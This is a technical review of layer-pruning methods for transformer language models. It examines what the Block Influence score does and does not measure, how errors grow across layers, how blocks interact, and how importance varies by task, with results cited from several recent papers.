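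In Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all the layers together. In Gemma 4 E4B it was 5.9 for the whole model. In OLMo 3 7B it fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterward, so training produced most of this selectivity.

Two early updates of equal length could therefore have very different effects on the final state, depending on whether they point along one of the few favored directions. Fernando and Guitchounts say that only about seven of Llama's input directions survive to the end, which is a stronger claim than their measure supports. Effective rank is relative, so it can be low because later layers erase most directions, or because they stretch a few enormously and leave the rest unchanged. The calculation also gave each layer only one token at a time, so it leaves out the effects that attention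 carries between tokens. It describes what later layers would do with a change in any direction, but not which directions the blocks actually write in.

### How changes grow and shrink in trained models

Block C magnifies a change elevenfold in one step. Basu and colleagues measured how much real layers magnify changes. They slightly disturbed the hidden states of six models and divided the relative error leaving each layer by the relative error entering it. A ratio above 1 means the relative error grows.

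| Model | Layer-to-layer steps in which the error shrinks | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 11 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 of 23 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 13 of 23 | 1.11 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 19 of 29 | 1.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 17 of 31 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 35 | 1.33 |

None of these layers comes close to block C, and in every model more than half of the steps reduce the error. This suggests that errors don't usually compound as strongly as they do in the proof, which is some reassurance for users of BI. But a ratio measured on a general disturbance may poorly predict the ratio for the particular direction in which a block writes. Fernando and Guitchounts found that, in layers 5 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, a single layer stretches its most amplified direction roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much as its least amplified one.

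How much a change grows also depends on its size and where it enters the model. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added random noise to the output of one layer of LLaMA-2-7B at a time and tracked it through the rest of the model. Noise with 1% of the hidden state's length grew relative to the hidden state when added in early layers. When added in most middle and late layers, it shrank, and the hidden state turned back toward its original direction. Results could differ substantially between layers only a few positions apart, so depth alone did not predict whether the noise would grow or shrink.

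Noise a hundred times weaker grew from every layer Jing and colleagues tested, including those from which the stronger noise had shrunk. They think that very small changes stay in the range where the first-order formula holds, and that many successive derivatives magnify them. Larger changes also alter the normalization and the attention weights, which can pull the hidden state back toward its usual path.

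Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, found a different pattern for small disturbances. They disturbed the embedding of a single token in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The disturbance grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, as the first-order formula predicts. Both experiments found growth in early layers, but their results differ on what late layers do to very small changes. The experiments used different models, so the difference in results may not have a single explanation.

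Jaca and colleagues also examined the parts of a block separately. Attention and the feed-forward network can both enlarge a disturbance, while normalization counteracts this by removing the part that points along the hidden state and dividing the rest by the hidden state's length. This supports BI to some extent, because BI is about half the square of the size of the result. For small updates in a model with RMSNorm, BI therefore measures how much a block changes the normalized vector that the next block reads, before that block's learned weights scale its entries by different amounts. The effect of the change on the next block's output depends on those weights.

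Later blocks also redirect a change, and one or two blocks are enough to do so noticeably. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) edited a hidden state in the GPT-OSS model directly, by about 2.5% of its length, and compared this with making the edit one or two blocks earlier. The earlier edits changed the same hidden state by about 3.0% and 3.5% of its length, and the cosines between these changes and the direct edit were about 0.81 and 0.65.

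*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) made much larger changes, moving hidden states to quite different positions. The states tended to return toward their usual path when moved in the middle of the model, but often did not when moved at the first layer or, especially, at the penultimate one, where hardly any layers remain to correct the change.

This could help explain why removing a middle block harms a model less than removing the first or last. But the noise results may not apply directly to block removal. Even a BI of 0.02 can mean an update 20 times as large as the stronger noise that Jing and colleagues used. A block's update is also not random. Later blocks have learned to use it, so they may not correct for its absence as they would for noise.

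### Degrees of locality

Measures of importance differ in how much of the rest of the model they take into account. The angular distance that Gromov and colleagues compute between h_l and h_(l+n) includes the response of the next n − 1 blocks to what block l added, but nothing after them. It also doesn't separate that response from changes those blocks would have made anyway. In the three-block example, the cosine across B and C is only 0.009, which correctly indicates that something important happens there. But most of the change comes from C deleting the large third entry, which has no effect on the answer. Isolating the effect of B requires running the model with and without it and comparing later hidden states.

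A measure can use information about error growth and still be local. Basu and colleagues ranked layers for removal by how far their error ratio was from 1, since a layer that does nothing passes errors on unchanged. When eight layers were removed, perplexity was 1.6 times as high with BI as with this ranking, although BI preserved accuracy better. A blend of the two worked best. But a layer's ratio depends only on how that layer changes incoming errors, not on what later layers do with its update, so the ranking's advantage in perplexity cannot come from using more information about later layers than BI does.

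Gradient-based estimates such as GateProbe cover the whole path to the output because the gradient contains the derivatives of all later blocks, but they do so only to first order. In the three-block example, where the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct class, one can compare such an estimate with the actual rise in the loss.

| Block removed | BI | First-order estimate of the change in loss | Actual rise in loss |
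|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.00050 | 1.31 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.00045 | 0.69 |

The gradient ranks the three blocks correctly, while BI ranks them in reverse order. But the gradient underestimates the damage from removing B by a factor of about 2,600. The intact model assigns its answer such a high probability that a small change in the scores barely affects the loss, and the gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

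Some methods use a second-order expansion of the loss, which includes its curvature as well as its gradient. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) applies such an expansion to the error that remains after the shortened model is repaired. A block can then get a low score even if removing it would do considerable damage at first, because the repair can compensate for the removal.

Output-based measures capture the effect of removing a block after it has passed through all the later blocks, including every non-linear effect. One version of FinerCut, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the same kind of angle as the local scores but measures it between the final outputs of the intact and shortened models. With a quarter of the layers of Llama3-8B removed, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 56.3% when the layers were chosen using this angle and 40.6% when they were chosen using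 BI.

The gap cannot be attributed solely to where the cosine is measured, because FinerCut also removes attention and feed-forward parts separately and recomputes its scores after every removal. When Hinostroza and colleagues tested both criteria under the same conditions, the cosine between final outputs did no better than BI. Comparing final outputs takes the later blocks into account, which removes the limitation that the theorem relies on, but the cosine still gives equal weight to changes that affect the answer and changes that do not.

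## Why removing a block can change only the scores of later blocks

When iterative pruning recomputes BI after removing a block, only the scores of later blocks can change. If an engineer removes block 20 and runs the same text again, blocks 0 to 19 keep exactly the same BI, however much the removal changes the model's output.

### The proof

A transformer computes its hidden states in order of depth. The text determines the embeddings h_0, block 0 turns them into h_1, and so on, so h_l depends only on the text and on blocks 0 to l − 1. Removing block k therefore leaves h_0 to h_k unchanged. The BI of an earlier block l compares h_l with h_(l+1). Since l + 1 is at most k, both states stay the same, and so does BI_l.

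Attention doesn't change this result, because a block before block k reads the other tokens' hidden states at its own depth, and the model computes those without block k too. The result also doesn't depend on the form of the blocks or the position of the normalization, as long as the model runs each block once and in order. The same proof covers relative magnitude, and it covers the angular distance across a group of blocks if the whole group comes before block k.

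After block k is removed, block k + 1 receives h_k instead of h_(k+1), so every later state can change, and the BI of a later block can rise or fall. Suppose one block adds 1 to the first entry of (0, 10) and a later block subtracts the first entry from itself. The later block turns (1, 10) back into (0, 10), which gives it a BI of 0.005. Without the earlier block, the later block receives (0, 10) and leaves it unchanged, so its BI falls to 0.

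*Lightweight and Post-Training Structured Pruning for On-Device Large Lanaguage Models* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this property in its pruning method. Each round removes the layer with the lowest BI and re-ranks only the layers after it. An engineer who has stored h_k can restart the model from there, so removing block 27 of 32 means rerunning just four blocks. An engineer who ranks blocks by removal damage has to test all the remaining blocks again, because the damage from removing any of them may have changed.

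### When earlier scores do change

The proof assumes that the text and the weights of the earlier blocks stay the same. Healing changes those weights because it adjusts weights throughout the model to reduce the error at the output, so removing a late block can affect the weights of early ones. Hinostroza and colleagues healed their pruned models by applying LoRA, a method that trains small additions to existing weight matrices, to the feed-forward networks. If training changes the feed-forward network of block 0, the hidden states at every later depth can differ, and so can every BI.

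Some procedures train the model between removals. *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (2024), for example, tests a version of iterative pruning with LoRA that removes eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time. The paper uses other criteria in that test, but if BI were used instead, any change in the score of a block before the removed one would come from the training.

Changing the weights before the cut does not always change the BI of the earlier blocks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose a length correction that alters these weights, but it only lengthens the hidden states without changing their direction, so the BI of those blocks stays the same.

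If the shortened model generates its own continuation, it may choose a different token than the original model, and that token becomes part of its input. From there on, even the embeddings differ, so the BI of block 0 can change. Scores for the prompt and any generated tokens before the first difference remain comparable. Switching to another calibration text between rounds causes the same problem.

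Comparing scores before and after a removal therefore requires running the same fixed text through both models. If the BI of a block before the removed one still changes by more than rounding error, the text, weights or code must differ between the two runs.

### Damage depends on blocks in both directions

Let D(j) be the damage from removing block j, measured as a difference from the intact model, such as the drop in accuracy. Let D(j, k) be the damage from removing both j and k. The interaction between the two blocks is

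I(j, k) = D(j, k) − D(j) − D(k).

If damage added up, the interaction would be 0. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) state in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* that, in general, damage does not add up.

The interaction I(j, k) is symmetric in j and k. Once block k is gone, removing j adds damage of D(j, k) − D(k), which equals D(j) + I(j, k). Once block j is gone, removing k adds D(k) + I(j, k). Removing either block therefore changes the importance of the other by the same amount, whichever comes first in the model. If removing an early block makes a late one 20 accuracy points more important, removing the late block makes the early one 20 points more important too. This equality holds for differences in accuracy or loss, but the two changes may differ if one expresses damage as a share of the shortened model's performance.

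Removing a block leaves the BI of every earlier block exactly unchanged. Changes in removal damage are instead symmetric, so removing block A changes the removal damage of block B by the same amount as removing B changes that of A.

A late block can't change what an early block computes, but it can affect how much the model's output depends on the result. The early block may write something that the late block would supply if it were missing, or something that only the late block uses.

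Interactions can also be negative, meaning that removing two blocks together does less harm than the sum of the harms from removing each alone. In a strong example, the damaged Llama-3-8B improved when Sieberling and colleagues removed more parts. Its perplexity fell on Wikipedia text and also on C4, where it dropped from 147.25 to 35.53.

### Two blocks that can replace each other

BI can miss an interaction between blocks. For example, suppose a token has the hidden state (0, 10), and the model answers correctly only if the first entry ends up as 1. An early block A sets that entry to 1, and a later block B sets it to 1 only if it is still 0. Ignoring normalization, a feed-forward network can implement B by adding ReLU(1 − x) to the first entry, where x is the entry's current value.

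| Blocks present | Final state | BI of A | BI of B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1, 10) | 0.005 | 0 | correct |
| B only | (1, 10) | – | 0.005 | correct |
| A only | (1, 10) | 0.005 | – | correct |
| Neither | (0, 10) | – | – | wrong |

Removing either block alone leaves accuracy at 100%, but removing both lowers it to 0, so the interaction is 100 points. Removing A raises B's BI from 0 to about 0.005, because B then writes the missing entry. Removing B makes A necessary, but A's BI stays at about 0.005.

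Iterative pruning by BI removes B first, since its score is 0. Recomputing the scores leaves A's unchanged, so if all other blocks score higher than 0.005, A is removed next, which ruins the model. One-shot pruning by accuracy can make the same mistake, because removing either block alone from the intact model seems harmless. Iterative pruning by accuracy avoids this mistake. After it removes one of the two blocks, the new scores show that the other is now essential, so it keeps that block.

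Blocks A and B could even have identical weights. If both added ReLU(1 − x), A would have the higher BI only because it comes first.

A gradient-based score, such as the one Sun and colleagues propose, can reflect the change in A's importance. While B is present, it compensates for any small reduction in A's update, so the output stays the same. Without B, the reduction has its full effect on the output. Removing B therefore changes the gradient at A's output, even though A's update stays the same.

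### Pruning Mistral-7B one block at a time

To track how scores change in a real model, Hinostroza and colleagues removed eight of Mistral-7B's 32 blocks one at a time and recomputed all scores after each removal. One set of runs used BI, and another used their accuracy-based relevance score. They used four datasets: MathInstruct (math problems), CodeAlpaca (programming tasks), LIMA (general instructions) and C4. Accuracy is again measured on the last token of each example.

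Removing a block changed the BI scores of only later blocks, as proved, and the changes were small. On MathInstruct, removing block 27 slightly raised the BI of later blocks. Block 28 had a low score at first, but its score rose after earlier blocks were removed, and the procedure kept it. Something similar happened to block 26.

With the accuracy-based score, importance shifted in both directions. On MathInstruct, block 17 was moderately important in the intact model and became highly important after later blocks were removed. Removing later blocks cannot change block 17's BI.

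Block 23 was harmful on this dataset, since removing it from the intact model raised accuracy by about 25%. Several other blocks had also seemed harmful, but they became neutral or useful after block 23 was removed. Block 31 became less important, and Hinostroza and colleagues speculate that it had been correcting the harmful effects of block 23. If so, the interaction between the two is negative, because block 31's correction is useful only when block 23 is present.

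The shifts depended on the dataset. On CodeAlpaca, no block was harmful at the start, and importance stayed fairly stable during the first removals. On C4 and LIMA, block 20 kept gaining importance as pruning went on.

The shifts greatly changed which blocks were chosen. Ranking the blocks once by accuracy on MathInstruct would have removed blocks 16, 19, 21, 23, 26, 27, 28 and 29, leaving an accuracy of 0.22. Iterative selection chose a different set and left an accuracy of 0.44. Hinostroza and colleagues measured both accuracies on the data they had used to choose the blocks, so the advantage may be smaller on new problems.

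With BI, the paper reports nearly identical results for one-shot and iterative selection. The order of removal explains much of this agreement. Suppose BI falls steadily from block 21 to block 28. Pruning then starts at block 28 and works backward, so no removal affects the scores of the remaining shallower candidates. If the scores of blocks 29 to 31 only rise, those blocks stay in the model, and the two methods choose the same set. They can differ only if a shallower block is removed before a deeper candidate, as block 27 was before block 28. The paper also notes that the two methods often chose different sets on C4 and LIMA.

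### How much recomputing matters in other models

Small changes in BI can still have large effects. Xu and colleagues compared one-shot and iterative selection by BI in LLaMA-2-7B. Both chose the same layers for the first removals, but after six removals, perplexity was almost twice as high with one-shot selection. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also found a clear benefit from recomputing BI in LLaMA-3-8B.

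These benefits can come only from changes in the scores of later blocks. If those scores rise, recomputing can save a block from removal only when an earlier block has already been removed. In the removal order that Sieberling and colleagues give for LLaMA-2-7B, blocks 28 and 29 come after blocks 25 to 27, so recomputing may well move 28 and 29 further down the list, though the two papers used different calibration texts.

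Averages can hide differences between the selected sets. The next table shows Hinostroza and colleagues' results for LLaMA-3-8B with a quarter of its blocks removed and each benchmark's own questions used for calibration.

| Criterion | Selection | BoolQ | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BI | one-shot | 70.4 | 71.1 | 35.1 | 59.9 |
| BI | iterative | 66.3 | 69.5 | 44.1 | 59.5 |
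| Accuracy | one-shot | 52.2 | 74.5 | 53.2 | 60.6 |
| Accuracy | iterative | 84.0 | 71.5 | 63.0 | 67.5 |

With BI, the two averages are almost equal, but the MMLU scores differ by nine points, so the removed blocks must have differed. With accuracy, recomputing raised the BoolQ score from about chance to above the intact model's, but lowered the HellaSwag score by three points.

Kim and colleagues found that recomputing the scores often makes little difference even with an output-based criterion. They pruned three models using perplexity on C4 and measured perplexity on C4, WikiText-2 and LAMBADA, a collection of passages from novels.

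| Model | Blocks removed | C4, one-shot | C4, iterative | Average of three, one-shot | Average of three, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 7 | 16.71 | 16.70 | 19.35 | 19.90 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 9 | 23.25 | 22.18 | 28.46 | 28.42 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7 | 16.72 | 16.58 | 21.02 | 19.77 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 9 | 22.71 | 21.71 | 28.19 | 49.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 22.20 | 19.92 | 25.42 | 23.06 |
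| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 29.51 | 23.97 | 32.42 | 27.56 |

On C4, the text used for calibration, iterative selection was always at least as good, but the gain was small in the Llama models. With nine blocks removed from LLaMA-3.1-8B, iterative selection improved perplexity on C4 but raised it from 41.02 to 93.28 on LAMBADA. Recomputing the scores had fitted the choice of blocks more closely to the calibration text.

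Kim and colleagues conclude that the calibration data and objective matter more than the search method. Their results for Qwen3-8B fit this conclusion less well. When they chose blocks by a criterion based on the model's answers to common-sense questions, iterative selection raised average accuracy from 55.39% to 60.99% with seven blocks removed, and from 53.30% to 60.11% with nine. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, iterative selection lowered accuracy by 1.5 points with seven removed and raised it by 0.3 with nine. They used one random seed and 64 calibration samples, so the smallest differences may be noise.

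Interactions between blocks are therefore strong in some models and tasks and weak in others. Where they are weak, it matters little that BI cannot reflect a change in an earlier block's importance. One cannot tell from the BI scores whether the interactions are strong or weak.

### Why BI rose after removals

Hinostroza and colleagues note that removing a block could in principle raise or lower the BI of later blocks. They saw only increases on MathInstruct and CodeAlpaca, and they describe the changes on C4 and LIMA as mostly increases. They do not explain why the scores tend to rise.

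A likely reason is that removing a block shortens the residual stream, though this is an inference, not a published finding. Later updates need not shrink with the stream, and the same update turns a shorter vector further. In the example of equal updates at right angles, removing one of the ten updates before a block raises that block's BI from 0.047 to 0.051. For the last block of 32, BI rises only from 0.0157 to 0.0163. Increases of this size would fit the slight changes in Mistral.

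Two results from other models support parts of this explanation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured that the stream grows in length across every block, and *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports that skipping a late layer has little effect on later updates. If removing a block shortens the stream but leaves later updates nearly the same, the BI of later blocks should go up.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* also suggests where BI might fall instead. It measured the cosine between each layer's update and the stream it is added to. After an initial phase, updates in much of the first half of the layers tended to point against the stream, which the paper interprets as erasing information. From around the middle, updates tended to strengthen what was already there. If a block erases what an earlier block added, removing the earlier block leaves less to erase,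 as in the example in which BI fell from 0.005 to 0. Pruning by BI would rarely produce this case because it mostly removes late blocks.

The scores may also increase because later blocks take over some of the missing work, as B does for A, or because they produce longer updates when their inputs are unfamiliar. Measuring the lengths of the stream and of the updates separately could distinguish these possibilities. If the shorter stream is the cause, the updates should keep roughly their old length.

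The length correction by Chen, Zhang and colleagues provides another test because it restores the stream's length after the cut. In the equal-updates example, it would lower the next block's BI from 0.051 back to 0.047. If the next block's BI in a real model were still higher than before the cut, even with the correction, the shorter stream could not fully explain the increase.

When B's BI rises because A is gone, B really has become more important. In the equal-updates example, removing one of 32 blocks raises every remaining update's share of the final stream's squared length from 1/32 to 1/31. The share rises equally for blocks before and after the cut, but BI rises only for those after it.

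### Stable scores and stable importance

Removing block 27 from a 32-block model leaves 31 scores. Those of blocks 0 to 26 cannot change, so only the last four can, and in Mistral such changes were slight. A chart of BI before and after the removal would therefore look almost the same whether or not the importance of the earlier blocks had changed. The scores of blocks 0 to 26 would stay the same even if the removal had reduced the model to guessing.

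One-shot pruning by BI benefits from this stability. He et al. chose to remove attention and feed-forward layers in one shot because it saves the computation needed for repeated scoring. But an unchanged ranking is not evidence that the earlier blocks are still as dispensable as they were in the intact model. Recomputing BI at every step does not provide that evidence either. Zhong et al. still found sharp losses at larger cuts when they did this, and they attribute those losses to the score's local nature.

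Before removing the next block that BI selects, an engineer can run the shortened model without that block on a few hundred examples of the intended task. This takes less computation than full iterative pruning by accuracy because each removal requires one additional test instead of one for every remaining block. In the two-block example, this test would show that A had become essential after B was removed.

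## What the score can and cannot say about a block's function

An engineer who has tested a shortened model does not need to know what the missing blocks used to do. An interpretability researcher does, and a BI score is several steps away from an answer. Three different claims are easy to confuse:

| Claim about a block | Direct evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It barely turns its input | BI on some text | Whether the output depends on the small change |
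| The model can do a task without it | Removal damage on that task | Whether other tasks depend on it, and whether other blocks took over its work |
| It does a particular job | The effect of changing what the block writes | Whether other blocks do the same job |

Each step down the table requires at least one more assumption. A low BI implies that removing the block is harmless only if the output does not depend strongly on small changes at that depth. This assumption fails for block 16 of OLMo, which has a low BI but causes large damage when removed. Harmless removal on one task implies that the block is dispensable in general only if that task resembles the untested ones. Inferring a block's function from removal damage requires assuming that other blocks do not compensate for the loss, and that the damage comes from losing that function and not from the unfamiliar hidden states that later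 blocks receive.

### Similar scores on every dataset

He and colleagues computed their scores on four calibration sets: the web text of C4 and the instruction sets CodeAlpaca, MathInstruct and LIMA. Hinostroza and colleagues report that the pattern was largely the same on every dataset, and they saw the same stability in OLMo. He and colleagues concluded from this consistency that some layers may be important or unimportant whatever the task, and they used a single calibration set in their experiments.

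Agreement across datasets would support this conclusion if BI measured a layer's importance for the task, but the scores can agree for reasons unrelated to the task. Layer outputs accumulate in the residual stream, which lowers BI with depth on any text. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, found redundant attention layers even in randomly initialized models. They attribute the redundancy to sparse attention patterns, overly similar token vectors, and small attention outputs. Because this redundancy appears before any training, it is poor evidence about which layers a task requires.

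In their earlier paper, He and colleagues also found that attention layers stayed redundant throughout training, and called this an inherent property. Hinostroza and colleagues tracked both BI and accuracy-based relevance through the training of OLMo and Pythia. BI changed similarly on every dataset, and most blocks' BI scores stayed the same or rose slowly. The accuracy-based relevance of the same blocks jumped up and down between checkpoints, and neither score had a clear relationship to the model's gains in accuracy. Some of the jumps may be noise, but a steady BI does not guarantee that a block's importance is steady.

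The removal experiments by He and colleagues also show how much the task matters. They removed either eight whole blocks, eight feed-forward networks or eight attention layers from Mistral-7B, each time choosing the ones whose input and output were most similar.

| Removed from Mistral-7B | BoolQ | HellaSwag | MMLU | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.7 | 83.2 | 62.5 | 66.8 |
| 8 blocks | 71.6 | 63.9 | 60.0 | 63.9 |
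| 8 feed-forward networks | 71.8 | 33.6 | 53.3 | 66.8 |
| 8 attention layers | 82.7 | 82.3 | 62.2 | 66.8 |

Without the eight feed-forward networks, the model did as well as before on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, but scored close to chance on HellaSwag. The idea that some layers are unimportant for any task fits the attention results much better, since none of the eight benchmark scores fell by more than two points.

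Even for attention, the conclusion depends on the tasks tested. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) skipped attention in the top layers of several models and kept the feed-forward networks. The models were surprisingly robust in some cases on questions about capital cities, reading comprehension and news summaries, but they fell to chance in every case on math exercises. The paper suggests that the model needs attention throughout its layers for these exercises because each token is critical to the answer. He and colleagues used eight benchmarks, none of which mainly tests arithmetic.

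### Importance maps based on accuracy

When Hinostroza and colleagues replaced BI with their accuracy-based relevance score, the maps differed from dataset to dataset. Removing block 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct and by about 1% on CodeAlpaca. Removing block 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on MathInstruct and lowered it by about 6% on CodeAlpaca. Mistral's blocks also mattered less for MMLU than for BoolQ, which the BI map does not show.

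To check that the contrast was not just an effect of the colors in the maps, they standardized both scores and calculated how much each block's score varied across datasets. The accuracy-based score varied more than BI in all three models, with p-values below one in a million on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired values. For Pythia the test statistic was 0, which means the accuracy-based score varied more than BI in all 32 blocks.

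This test shows that the variation is larger, but not that the tasks cause all of it. On the instruction sets and C4, BI for Mistral is an average over 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens, about a million tokens per dataset, so it has almost no sampling noise. Accuracy on those datasets depends only on the last token of each example. With 500 examples and an accuracy near 50%, its standard error is about 2 points. Noise of that size could explain part of a 6% loss, but not a 41% loss.

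Standardizing may also exaggerate the contrast. Pythia's first block had a BI so far above the others that Hinostroza and colleagues had to give it a separate color scale. Including such an outlier in the standardization would inflate the standard deviation and squeeze the other blocks' scores together on every dataset. To check for noise, each dataset could be split in half. If a block's relevance differs much more between datasets than between halves of the same dataset, noise cannot be the main cause.

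The BI and accuracy maps also come from different inputs. For BI, Hinostroza and colleagues joined many examples into long sequences, and in the multiple-choice tasks they listed all the answer options in the prompt. For accuracy, they ran each example separately and compared the probabilities of the options one at a time. Part of the difference between the maps may reflect this change in format, but the format cannot explain the differences within the accuracy map, because MathInstruct and CodeAlpaca went through the same procedure. The result for block 14 is strong evidence that importance depends on the task, but it does not show that block 14 does mathematics.

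### Do deep blocks serve reasoning?

Gromov and colleagues tried to infer what deep blocks do from the effects of pruning them. MMLU accuracy survived the removal of many deep blocks, but the prediction of ordinary text got worse. The researchers considered whether these blocks serve complicated computations such as reasoning, or whether the model depends on them when it has to generate many tokens before answering.

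"The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" tests the pruned Llama-2-70B on GSM8K (grade-school math problems), HellaSwag, and a version of MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning first. GSM8K and HellaSwag scores fell as soon as any blocks were removed, while scores on MMLU with written reasoning stayed fairly flat at first, much like those on ordinary MMLU. The paper calls this "some initial evidence" that the deeper layers matter for reasoning. Its introduction goes further, saying that shallow layers likely play a critical role in storing knowledge while deep ones are important for higher-level computations. But its open questions include whether knowledge is stored in shallow or middle layers or spread throughout the model.

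The claim about knowledge has better support because it rests on experiments that removed blocks. If a model can answer MMLU questions without its deep blocks, the remaining blocks are enough to answer them. But the deep blocks may contain some of the same knowledge, so it may not be confined to the shallow ones.

The claim about reasoning depends on comparing tasks that differ in more than how much reasoning they need. GSM8K requires a worked solution and an exact number, so one bad step can make the answer wrong. If damage to the model adds a 1% risk of a fatal error at each token, only 37% of 100-token solutions avoid such an error. MMLU with written reasoning should also show errors accumulating, but it is a weak check. The intact model scored about 43% with written reasoning and 69% without it, so its answers may not have depended much on the reasoning.

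Accumulated errors cannot explain the fall on HellaSwag, which requires no generation. But the standard evaluation selects whichever of four endings the model assigns the highest probability, so the score depends on how well the model predicts text. Gromov and colleagues note that both scores fell as text prediction worsened. Deep blocks might matter to HellaSwag because they refine next-token probabilities, without having a special role in reasoning.

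Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaMA-3-8B. Pruning by similarity gave the same broad pattern as before. MMLU accuracy was stable at first, while HellaSwag and especially GSM8K declined. When they instead chose which blocks to remove by accuracy on each task's own training questions, HellaSwag stayed above 75% with 22% of the blocks removed, and GSM8K dropped only slightly with two removed. They conclude that similarity does not identify the blocks that are irrelevant to reasoning.

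The original study and the accuracy-based selection differ in several ways. LLaMA-3-8B is much smaller and newer than Llama-2-70B, although applying the original method to LLaMA-3-8B reduces that problem. Gromov and colleagues removed one run of consecutive blocks, whereas the accuracy-based method removed blocks one at a time and recomputed the scores. When Hinostroza and colleagues also used BI iteratively, the drop on HellaSwag became less abrupt, so the selection procedure explains part of the difference. The accuracy-based method also has the advantage of selecting blocks with the task's own labeled questions, which the similarity score does not use.

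That advantage matters less for deciding whether HellaSwag requires every block, because one set of seven dispensable blocks is enough to show that it does not, however the set is found. The number of removed blocks does not indicate their depth, so it cannot show whether deep blocks in particular serve reasoning. GSM8K also remained more fragile than the other tasks.

Pruning eight blocks of LLaMA-3-8B by BI lowered its MMLU score from 65.1 to 44.1 and its HellaSwag score from 78.9 to 69.5. Measured above the 25 points expected from guessing, these are losses of about 52% and 17%. If the removed blocks served reasoning more than knowledge, one would expect the larger loss on HellaSwag. The model may have passed the point at which its MMLU score collapses, but in that case the apparent division of labor between blocks depends on how many one removes.

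The case would be stronger with the opposite result, a removal of similar size that damages knowledge and spares reasoning. Without it, the simplest explanation is that scores on some tests are less sensitive to damage than scores on others.

### Redundant for what purpose?

Kim and colleagues argue that a block's redundancy depends on the model, the data and the objective used to judge the damage from removing it. They compared seven ways of searching for blocks to remove, from one-shot ranking to a genetic algorithm, on LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each search used either perplexity on C4 or a measure of how strongly the model favors the right answers to common-sense questions.

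When the objective was perplexity, the searches mostly removed neighboring blocks in the middle and later part of the model, while with the common-sense objective they removed blocks that were more spread out.

Kim and colleagues measured agreement between two search methods by dividing the number of blocks both removed by the number either removed. Two sets of seven that share five blocks score 5/9, or 0.56. With perplexity, the average was 0.63 for the LLaMA models but 0.36 for Qwen3-8B. When seven methods each removed seven blocks from Qwen3-8B, their choices covered 19 different blocks and had none in common. The search method therefore also affects which blocks look redundant in that model.

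Pruning with two different objectives can produce models that choose between answers about equally well, even though one has lost nearly all ability to predict text. After one-shot removal of nine blocks from Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on common-sense and related benchmarks was 54.7% with the perplexity objective and 53.3% with the common-sense objective, but average perplexity was 32 and about 54,000, respectively.

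Kim and colleagues changed the data and the objective together, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects. The objective had the dominant effect on perplexity but not on accuracy, where changing the objective moved the average by at most 5.8 points and changing the search method moved it by up to 7.5. They also did not include BI in the comparison. Still, their results are a problem for any single ranking, because BI has no adjustable objective and its pattern hardly changes with the calibration text.

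*Task-aware Block Pruning with Output Distribution Signals for Large Language Models* (Jo, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tries to connect a block's score to the task while using little computation. It applies a copy of the model's final output matrix after every block, which gives a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question at each depth. One of its scores is the share of questions for which a block lowers the entropy of these probabilities, making the prediction more certain. The method removes the blocks with the lowest share.

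After calibration on 1,024 easy science questions, the method removed eight blocks from LLaMA-3-8B, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 76.5% to 60.9%. Accuracy was 56.6% with the best competing method based on perplexity and 56.1% with a method that removes attention and feed-forward layers by cosine similarity.

Task-specific data helped less consistently. In a separate comparison, the entropy-based score gave 62.9% when calibrated on questions and 58.0% in its best version calibrated on Wikipedia text. Another score, which measures only the size of the change and not its direction, did slightly better with Wikipedia text (59.6%) than with questions (58.9%).

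This method uses more relevant information than BI, but it is still local because it compares the hidden states on either side of a block through one fixed matrix, without using later blocks. A block that writes an intermediate result for a later block to use may leave the current answer probabilities unchanged and so receive a low score. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that such statistics may not reflect a block's causal contribution to successful reasoning.

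### What removal damage leaves out

Measuring removal damage on the right task solves many of these problems, but it still does not identify a block's function. The damage can understate a block's direct effect because other blocks compensate. Suppose a block adds 3 to the score of the correct answer and later blocks add 2, for a total of 5. If the later blocks add 4.5 once the block is removed, the score falls by only 0.5, one-sixth of the block's direct effect.

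Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 paper by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, studied it in factual recall and found that removing one attention layer caused another layer to compensate. It also found late feed-forward networks that normally suppress the most likely token. If such a network suppresses the token less when the evidence for it weakens, this offsets part of the loss. The effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout is not their only cause.

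In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads in several model families. Self-repair was common but incomplete, and it varied a lot from prompt to prompt, sometimes more than making up for the loss. Some of it came from the final normalization, because removing a head can shorten the hidden state, and normalization then scales up what remains. This rescaling requires no backup component, so even strong compensation does not prove that two components do the same job.

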